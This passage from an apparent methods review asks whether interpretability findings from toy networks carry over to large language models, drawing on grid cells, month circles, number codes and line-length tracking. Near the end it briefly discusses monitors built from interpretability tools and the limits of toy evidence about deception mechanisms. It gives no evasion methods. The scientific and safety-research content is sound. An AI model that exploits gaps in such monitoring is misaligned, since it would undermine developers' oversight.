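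- **From calendars to sums.** Copying the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Together, such answers made up more than 60% of cases. Every period that the team found divides 100, so 14 and 114 lie at the same point on every circle, which would explain the confusion.
- **Removing neurons.** Silencing 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there, cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Silencing all the others in that layer left it at 86%. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are subsets of these 28.

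Some interventions used month questions that the model had answered wrongly. In 63% of these, the copied state still produced the correct sum. The model often fails at the last step, converting the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse this step.

A researcher relying on the toy model would have looked for a twelve-position clock, and the month circle would have seemed to confirm it. One likely reason for the difference is that a toy network learns a single task, whereas a language model also has to add ordinary numbers and can reuse what it has learned. The result comes from one model, and Feucht and colleagues warn that it may not generalise. They also had to enlarge the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers.

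The designers' choice of neuron may also partly determine how a model adds. Unlike GPT-J's neurons, Llama's multiply two signals. In about 17 of the 28 Llama neurons, one signal follows the month, weekday or hour and the other follows the number to add, so these neurons could supply the products that the clock algorithm needs.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the circles another way, by training Llama-3.1-8B to place its inputs more exactly on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on month questions, some of which required adding up to 95 months, rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. With ordinary training on the answers, it reached 71.9%.

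However, accuracy barely changed (37.3%) when the team copied only the sharpened circles into the original model. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the activity had changed most, so training on the circles must also have improved other parts of the computation. This fits the earlier result on wrong answers, because cleaner inputs cannot help much if the model already has the right sum and fails to convert it.

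### Calendar circles from word statistics

If Llama does not use the month circle to add months, its presence needs another explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from the text that models learn from. They start with word embeddings, simple models that assign each word a fixed list of numbers. Such models learn from a table of how often words occur near each other, compared with chance:

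M(i, j) ≈ log[ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

The table has an entry for each pair of words i and j, calculated from the probability P(i, j) that they occur together and their separate probabilities P(i) and P(j). Earlier work showed that the embeddings consist of the table's leading eigenvectors. In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the month table is therefore a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of such a table are waves around the year.

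Co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between two months, so a wave with n cycles per year has a power proportional to

1 / (1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ is the distance, in half-years, over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of e. If that takes three months, σ is 0.5 and the wave with one cycle per year has about three times the power of the wave with two. Its cosine and sine give each month its two largest coordinates, and these place the months on a circle.

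Sorscher and colleagues' theory of grid cells applies the same mathematics to positions in an arena instead of times of year. Word statistics favour the longest wave that fits in the year, just as a plain Gaussian place-cell target favours the longest wave that fits in the arena. But a modeller chose the arena, while the length of the year is a fact about the world that the text reflects.

The theory also predicts ripples from the faster waves. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows one, with the months rising and falling in a third dimension as they go round the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and uses it to explain why embeddings of musical chords contain the circle of fifths.

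Karkada and colleagues then deleted every month-month entry from the table, and the circle remained. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, so December and January still resemble each other in the words they appear with. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months recovered their order, but adding number words did not. This is strong evidence that the circle comes from seasonal patterns throughout the text. The proofs cover only word embeddings, although the predicted shapes also match those in large language models.

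Word statistics in the training data explain the month circle better than calendar arithmetic does, because the circle appears in models that never do arithmetic. Those statistics are arguably part of the task structure, since a language model's task is to predict text, but the circle is still no evidence of how a model answers questions about months.

Finding the weekdays arranged in a circle does not show that a model represents the values between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the weekday circle in an early layer, and the output changed in seven steps. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the position of a day by at most 6.3°, compared with at least 44° between neighbouring days. Pushing the activations towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. They also found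 signs of seven separate states in Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. The smooth ring therefore seems to come from the curve researchers draw through the seven points.

### Number codes need more than the right data

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, including models that are not transformers, and in classical word embeddings. They found the same peaks in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

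The count works like the smoothed noise in the grid-cell studies. Since it has peaks without any learning, peaks alone cannot show that a model has learned useful structure. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activity, to identify remainders such as a number's last digit. They scored it from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect) and retrained a transformer with 300 million parameters on altered text:

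| Change to the training text | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Score for the last digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | yes | 85 |
| At most one number in each sequence | yes | 45 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | yes | 29 |
| Every number redrawn at random, by frequency | yes | about 0 |

The usable code therefore depends on which words and numbers occur together, while the peaks need only the frequencies. The modeller's choices also mattered. Trained on the original text, the transformer scored 72 with AdamW, a common optimiser, and 85 with another optimiser, Muon. An LSTM trained on the same text had even larger peaks but scored about 0. Adding residual connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged, allowed the LSTM to learn the code.

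Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokeniser split them into groups of three, the same decimal code appeared with both optimisers. The code did not appear when the numbers had at most three digits and each was a single token. The representations there varied with the optimiser and the seed, and under AdamW the network generalised with one seed but not with the other.

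The explanation is that splitting long numbers into groups creates a modular problem. The last group of the answer is the sum of the last groups of the inputs, modulo 1,000, and the periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. The split depends on the tokeniser rather than on arithmetic, so "addition requires circles" is too broad. With only two seeds per optimiser, the experiment shows that results can vary but not how often.

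### Tracking the length of a line

The closest parallel to place cells in a language model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. The study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to infer how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits.

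Ten features found with a dictionary tool each respond to a range of character counts. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Together the features cover the line much as place cells cover a track. The average activities for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, rotate this curve to align it with a similar curve for the line width. Each head responds most strongly at a particular distance from the end of the line, so several heads together give a precise estimate of the space left.

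The team tested the account causally in three ways:

- Removing the directions that carry the character count greatly harmed the prediction of line breaks but had little effect on other predictions.
- In a line with 42 characters, replacing the activity for that count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.
- The pair "@@" marks positions in listings of code changes, and the team had seen the counting heads respond to it. Inserting it into ordinary text drew their attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other character pairs had only moderate effects.

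The third test is the most convincing, because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to predict an error. But all of these interventions were in a single model.

The resemblance to place cells also depends partly on the use of dictionaries, which divide curves into separate features. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They found similar features with dictionaries of different sizes, but the evidence for the curve is stronger because it also appears in plain averages and in probes.

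T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open-weight models. Linear probes could read the position in a line fairly well in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The probe explained up to 87% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B but only 36% in GPT-2. The best layer ranged from 3 to 18, whereas the count was already clear after layer 1 in Claude. These results are correlational. T-Tech also wrapped all its text at 150 characters, so the period of about 155 that it fitted in the stronger models may reflect that choice.

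Todd and colleagues provide some causal evidence from a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Training it only to follow an ideal helix for the character count reduced its average line-break error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while training it directly on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested four related tasks, such as tracking bracket depth and indentation, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Place-cell-like tiling, in which features tile a one-dimensional curve, appeared only when the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens.

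### Why large models resist the usual checks

The grid-cell dispute advanced because critics could retrain thousands of networks and change one setting at a time. Researchers can rarely do this with large language models, because developers usually release only one training run of each. If Llama-3.1-8B has 28 addition neurons, nobody outside its developer can check whether training it with a different random seed would also produce them.

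Next-word prediction also combines many tasks, so researchers cannot remove month arithmetic from it the way they can remove the place-cell target from a toy network. Doing so would change the text in many other ways. Many of the modeller's choices are unpublished, and outsiders cannot inspect Claude's weights or training data, so they cannot repeat the line-length study on the same model or tell which settings mattered.

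Duplicated functions, which can hide a mechanism from ablation, are probably common in language models too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that these models produce answers through many parallel mechanisms, and that several different combinations of them may be enough for a task. Finding one mechanism therefore does not rule out others.

Three methods partially substitute for retraining a large model, and the most direct is to repeat pretraining at a smaller scale. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) released 45 new runs of the Pythia models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size with the originals. Training was generally very consistent across seeds, though a few runs were outliers.

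Researchers could already use these runs to check whether the line-length curve forms in all ten models the size of Pythia-410m, which T-Tech found predicts 63.8% of line breaks correctly. They cannot use the collection to check the addition results in Pythia-6.9B, which is about 17 times as large. The collection also varies only the seed, so a pattern present in every run could still depend on the shared architecture or tokeniser.

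Checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training, show when a code appears and whether an ability appears with it. In Fu and colleagues' transformer, the peaks and the probe scores gradually rose together. But the checkpoints all come from one run, so they are not independent evidence about what another run would learn.

Comparing families of open models tests whether a result holds when many things change at once. Agreement between families is stronger evidence than agreement between seeds, although the families are trained on overlapping text and mostly use similar architectures. When families disagree, the cause is difficult to identify. For example, GPT-2 XL predicts only 19.7% of line breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the training data are responsible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

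### Strong and weak universality

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list universality among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. *A Toy Model of Universality* distinguished strong from weak universality. Strong universality means networks trained on similar data form the same features and circuits. Weak universality means they follow shared principles or draw on a limited family of solutions, but the features and circuits of any one network are partly arbitrary.

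The best evidence for the strong version concerns number features. Fu and colleagues could read parity, the last digit and the remainder after division by 5 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, though their own LSTM was an exception. There is less evidence about circuits, and it is less favourable. The GPT-2 and Pythia families seem to identify indirect objects in different ways, and no one has yet shown that another model has Llama's shared adding mechanism.

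Weak universality has much more support, including the waves in toy modular addition and the cores shared by six language models, but it is also much easier to satisfy. The claim that networks use waves to add fits both a model that counts months in twelves and one that counts them in tens, so researchers could not have used it to predict what Feucht and colleagues found. Researchers can test a weak claim only if they specify in advance what may vary.

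Some researchers are pursuing goals that depend less on either version. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving from complete explanations of neural networks to safety work that can pay off within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were improving and already supported monitors in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor does not need to reveal a mechanism that all models share, but its developers must revalidate it for each new model.

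## How to check a toy finding before generalising it

Researchers have no agreed way to decide whether an interpretation of one network applies to others, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, points out. The disputes over grid cells and modular addition nevertheless suggest a sequence of checks:

1. State the claim and its level: single units, geometry, dynamics or algorithm.
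2. List every choice that the task does not dictate.
3. Fix the measure, the threshold and the null distribution before the main runs.
4. Vary the seed, then the architecture, then the objective and the data.
5. Put a positive control and an untrained control through the same analysis.
6. Intervene on the pattern and measure the effect on the task.
7. Predict a case that nobody has examined yet, and test the prediction.
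8. Report the share of successful networks that show the pattern.

The first three steps have to come before the main runs, because researchers who have seen the results can no longer make these decisions independently of them.

### Wording the claim

A single network that solves a task without a pattern refutes the claim that the task requires it, but testing whether training tends to produce the pattern means counting how many runs develop it. Papers often leave unclear which claim is intended. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* concludes that predicting the next observation is "sufficient" for grid and place codes, which could mean that every such network develops both codes or only that many do. Because the paper also reports regimes in which place cells dominate, the safer reading is that the claim holds over a range of settings.

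The level at which a finding is stated matters because some properties of a network are much more repeatable than others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that attend mostly to the token just before the current one, using four sizes of Pythia with nine seeds each. These heads usually formed after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

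*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar result for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word. This ability developed along much the same course with every seed of Pythia-14M, but the layer containing the key heads varied. In both cases, a researcher with one run could have generalised correctly about timing but wrongly about location. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not show that they have the same function in every run.

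### Choosing the null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the whole analysis on altered networks that keep the architecture but lose the computation in question. Researchers can randomise all the weights, reinitialise one block of them, rotate the activity at random, use a partly trained checkpoint or shuffle the labels. If b of B altered networks score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

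p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level. With 19 altered networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

The alteration must match the level of the claim. A random rotation mixes the units' activities but preserves distances and angles, so it can serve as a null for claims about single units but not for claims about geometry.

Screening thousands of units also makes it likely that some will pass by chance, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* suggests that statisticians develop tests for this situation. The simplest existing correction divides the significance level by the number of units. For 4,096 units, the formula above would then require more than 80,000 null values before any unit could pass. Comparing real and altered networks on a single score, such as the number of units above the threshold, takes less computation.

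### Separating exploration from the test

Researchers usually have to look at some results before they know what to measure. This does no harm if they then test the claim on new runs. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) did this with one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97, testing the claim that a checkpoint responds to a disturbance in a reproducible way.

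Truong first trained five pairs of networks to develop the design. The two networks in a pair had the same seed and differed only in weight decay. Truong then fixed the rule for selecting checkpoints, the measure and the time horizon before training ten new pairs.

Truong disturbed training by tripling the weight decay for 200 steps, then compared the test loss after 500 steps with that of an undisturbed copy trained on the same batches. This was repeated three times per checkpoint. Once differences between runs were removed, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the remaining variance (95% interval 89% to 97%), and chance variation between repeats accounted for the rest. To calculate the interval, Truong resampled the ten pairs instead of treating the 114 checkpoints as independent.

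The study's other analyses use all fifteen pairs, and Truong labels them development results because some of that data had shaped the choice of measurements. Truong also calls the overall design "development-informed rather than fully preregistered", since several choices changed during the pilot. The confirmation therefore covers only one claim, tested on new seeds of one kind of network, and does not extend to other tasks or architectures.

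*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and which models they tried during development, because the prompt they register may be the one that happened to produce the expected pattern. For a toy network, the equivalent is a list of the targets, penalties and architectures the team tried before the pattern appeared. It would help readers judge how far the team had implicitly made the pattern part of its own loss function, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue that grid-cell researchers did.

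### The arithmetic of seeds

Suppose that a setting produces the pattern in a fraction p of training runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 63%, three runs all fail about 5% of the time, so three failures rule out only rates above 63% at 95% confidence. It takes 59 runs without a success to bring the bound down to 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The same calculation applies in reverse when every run succeeds:

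| Runs | If none succeeds, the rate is below | If all succeed, the rate is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

A pattern that appeared in all ten public runs of a Pythia model could still be missing from a quarter of all possible runs.

Mixed results also leave a wide range of possible success rates. One success in three runs is compatible with true rates from about 1% to 91%. At a rate of 1%, three runs produce at least one success about 3% of the time, and at 91% they produce at most one success about 2% of the time. This range allows for error at both ends, while each bound in the table allows for it at only one. Ten successes in 20 runs leave a range from 27% to 73%.

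### Selected settings and chosen ranges

These figures are valid only if the researchers chose the setting before they saw its results. Suppose that 100 settings each produce the pattern in 30% of runs, and a team trains three networks at each. There is a 94% chance that at least one setting produces the pattern in all three runs. If the team publishes only that setting, a reader who uses the table will conclude that its rate is above 37%, although it is 30%. The team can avoid this by retraining the selected setting with new seeds and counting only the new runs.

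Schaeffer and colleagues singled out one height ratio in the DoG sweep because it produced the only successful run among 1,086. That success therefore cannot count as a fair sample of the setting's success rate, and the range of 1% to 91% does not apply. The other two runs at that ratio are better evidence, but two failures rule out only success rates above 78%. Running new seeds at that ratio would show whether the setting works occasionally or the run was a fluke.

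A sweep's overall success rate also depends on its range. Suppose grid units form at every target width from 11 to 13 cm and at no other. If two teams with identically behaving networks sample widths evenly, a team that sweeps from 11 to 13 cm will report 100% success, and a team that sweeps from 8 to 20 cm will report 17%. Sorscher and colleagues' reply and the critics' sweep covered these two ranges, so their overall rates would not be comparable even if the two groups agreed about every individual width. Researchers can use an overall rate to draw conclusions about animals only if they have an independent reason for the range, such as measurements of real place fields.

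### Varying more than the seed

Changing the random seed is a sensible first check because it is simple and leaves the rest of the experiment intact. Training other architectures then tests whether the finding depends on the type of network, and changing the objective and data tests whether it depends on how the researchers posed the task.

Testing every combination of six choices with three options each means 729 combinations, or about 43,000 runs at 59 seeds per combination. Changing one choice at a time from a baseline takes 13 settings and 767 runs, but it can miss choices that matter only in combination. For example, a network in *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) needed explicit penalties to form hexagonal maps when it encoded static positions, but the maps formed without those penalties when it was coupled to a recurrent network that path-integrates. A researcher who had tested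 the penalties only in the static network could have mistaken them for a general requirement.

A smaller test is to draw 59 combinations of settings at random from a stated range and train one network with each. If no network shows the pattern, the pattern's average rate over that range is below 5% at 95% confidence. This is enough to reject a claim that the pattern is generic, though a small region of the range could still produce it reliably.

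### Controls

A positive control shows whether the analysis could have detected the pattern if it had been there. In one of the development analyses, Truong tested whether fifteen internal measurements, such as the spread of a network's weights, helped find checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. They appeared to improve the matching by 16.1%. Truong then shuffled the part of each measurement that could not be predicted from the loss and the overall size of the weights. In 30 of 100 shuffles, the improvement was at least as large as the original, so the gain was not evidence that the measurements added anything useful.

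The negative result could also have meant that the test was too weak, so Truong added an artificial signal of known strength. The test detected this signal reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the corresponding signal in the real measurements. The result therefore makes a strong signal of that type unlikely but does not rule out a weak one.

An untrained network shows how much of the pattern appears without learning. Dictionary learning found readable features in untrained language models, for instance. But this comparison does not separate the effect of the task from the effect of training in general. For that, researchers need a network trained in nearly the same way without the task. In the grid-cell dispute, Sorscher and colleagues' one-layer networks provided this comparison, and they formed grids even though they had no movements to add up.

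### Interventions and new predictions

As in the ablation studies, researchers should compare the damage from an intervention with the damage from a random one of equal size. They should also test a new case where rival explanations predict different results. For example, grid units disappeared when the place-cell targets became more varied, as they should if the target's spatial frequency produces them. If path integration produced them, they should have survived.

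Schaeffer and colleagues treat the hand-built circuit models of grid cells as the standard for prediction. These models implied that the relationships between pairs of grid cells would stay the same across environments and behavioural states, which experimenters later confirmed. This is stronger evidence for the models than reproducing a hexagonal map, because the modellers could not have adjusted their networks to fit recordings that did not yet exist.

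### The grid claim, step by step

The table applies the eight steps to the claim that path integration produces grid units, which here means that networks generally develop such units when they learn to track position.

| Step | Evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Claim and level | It concerns single units in any network that learns the task | Testable, but very broad |
| 2. Choices | The Stanford group's earlier papers described a DoG target, while their code used a DoS | Incomplete |
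| 3. Measure, threshold, null | DeepMind's units scored no higher than smoothed noise | Inadequate in an influential early study |
| 4. Variation | Several architectures formed grids on suitable targets, but none did on Cartesian, polar or plain Gaussian targets in the main sweep | Fails when the target changes |
| 5. Controls | The analysis detected grids in DoS networks, but Sorscher and colleagues also obtained grids without velocity input | Fails, because grids do not need the task |
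| 6. Intervention | Schøyen and colleagues found band units crucial and grid units not, though larger removals of grid units did harm in another study | Mixed |
| 7. New case | Networks with more varied place-cell targets tracked position without grids | Fails |
| 8. Share of successes | Fewer than 10% of successful networks had possible grid units, in a sweep centred on favourable settings | Fails as a general tendency |

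A better, narrower claim is that networks with ReLU units often develop hexagonal maps if they have to output a DoS target of a suitable width. This describes a class of networks and no longer treats path integration as the cause.

The table also does not show that real grid cells play no part in path integration. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* makes this point about its own network, which has no grid cells. The network shows that other cells can perform path integration, but finding out which cells do so in an animal requires animal experiments.

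### What each outcome licenses

If a pattern scores above its null and intervening on it has the predicted effect, researchers can make a claim about the network they tested, such as that silencing certain units will damage a certain behaviour. They cannot yet say that retraining would produce the same units.

If a pattern reappears in a high proportion of networks trained from new random seeds, researchers can extend the claim to networks trained with the same recipe. If it also persists when they vary the architecture, objective and data, they can extend the claim to the class of networks they sampled from. Even a large sweep cannot show that every possible network trained on a task must develop the pattern. That requires a mathematical argument, preferably one that researchers work out before training, as Jeong and colleagues did for permutations.

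Even a very robust toy result provides only a hypothesis about a frontier model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly advises scientists who use networks to study something else that mechanisms found in a model should suggest hypotheses, not replace independent tests. A useful hypothesis specifies what activity to look for, how to intervene on it and which result would count against it. The hypothesis that a language model adds months on a twelve-position clock met this standard, and the interventions in Llama-3.1-8B counted against it.

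Failing to find a mechanism in toy networks does not justify a confident claim that a frontier model lacks it. If 59 small networks all lack a mechanism for deception, this puts an upper bound on how often such networks develop one, but the bound may not hold for a larger model with different data and objectives. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable results from circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network behind a behaviour, can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. An argument that a deployed model is safe because of a particular mechanism should therefore include tests of that mechanism in that model.

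### Costs

For toy networks, these checks often need little computing power. Truong used a single workstation GPU, and Trott ran the Pythia analysis on a laptop because other researchers had already trained and released the models. Time can be a bigger constraint. Dorrell and Whittington observe that researchers have argued intensely about grid cells for a decade, partly because so many choices in architecture, training and regularisation could have caused a result. They recommend simplifying a model until theorists can analyse it, then using the theory to guide further experiments.

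Checking a finding across training runs is much harder for large language models, because outsiders rarely have more than one run of each. Trott argues that this makes generalisation harder to study but no less important, and adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. Developers built them for particular commercial or research purposes. The calculation for random seeds therefore does not apply to a comparison of, say, five public models. A pattern that appears in all five is useful evidence, but it does not establish a rate of at least 55% among all language models.

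### When a fragile pattern is the real mechanism

The best objection to this procedure is that researchers often care about a single system. A pattern that appears in 1% of toy networks could still be the one the brain uses, which is why Dorrell and Whittington say that fine-tuning is not fatal. Similarly, a company that wants to monitor one deployed model doesn't need that model's mechanism to appear in others.

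This is a good reason not to discard fragile patterns. But it also means the toy result provides little evidence that the system uses the pattern, so tests on the system itself have to provide more. Suppose a test detects a mechanism 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. A positive result raises the probability that the mechanism is present from 90% to 99%, but from 5% to only 32%. In the second case, a second, independent positive result raises it to 81%.

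The success rate in a toy sweep is a poor estimate of that initial chance, because neither evolution nor an AI developer picks settings at random from the researchers' range. Evidence about the system's actual settings is a better guide. For grid cells, a recording that showed an inhibitory surround in the input to place cells would make the DoS account much more plausible, even if most networks in a sweep still failed to develop grids.
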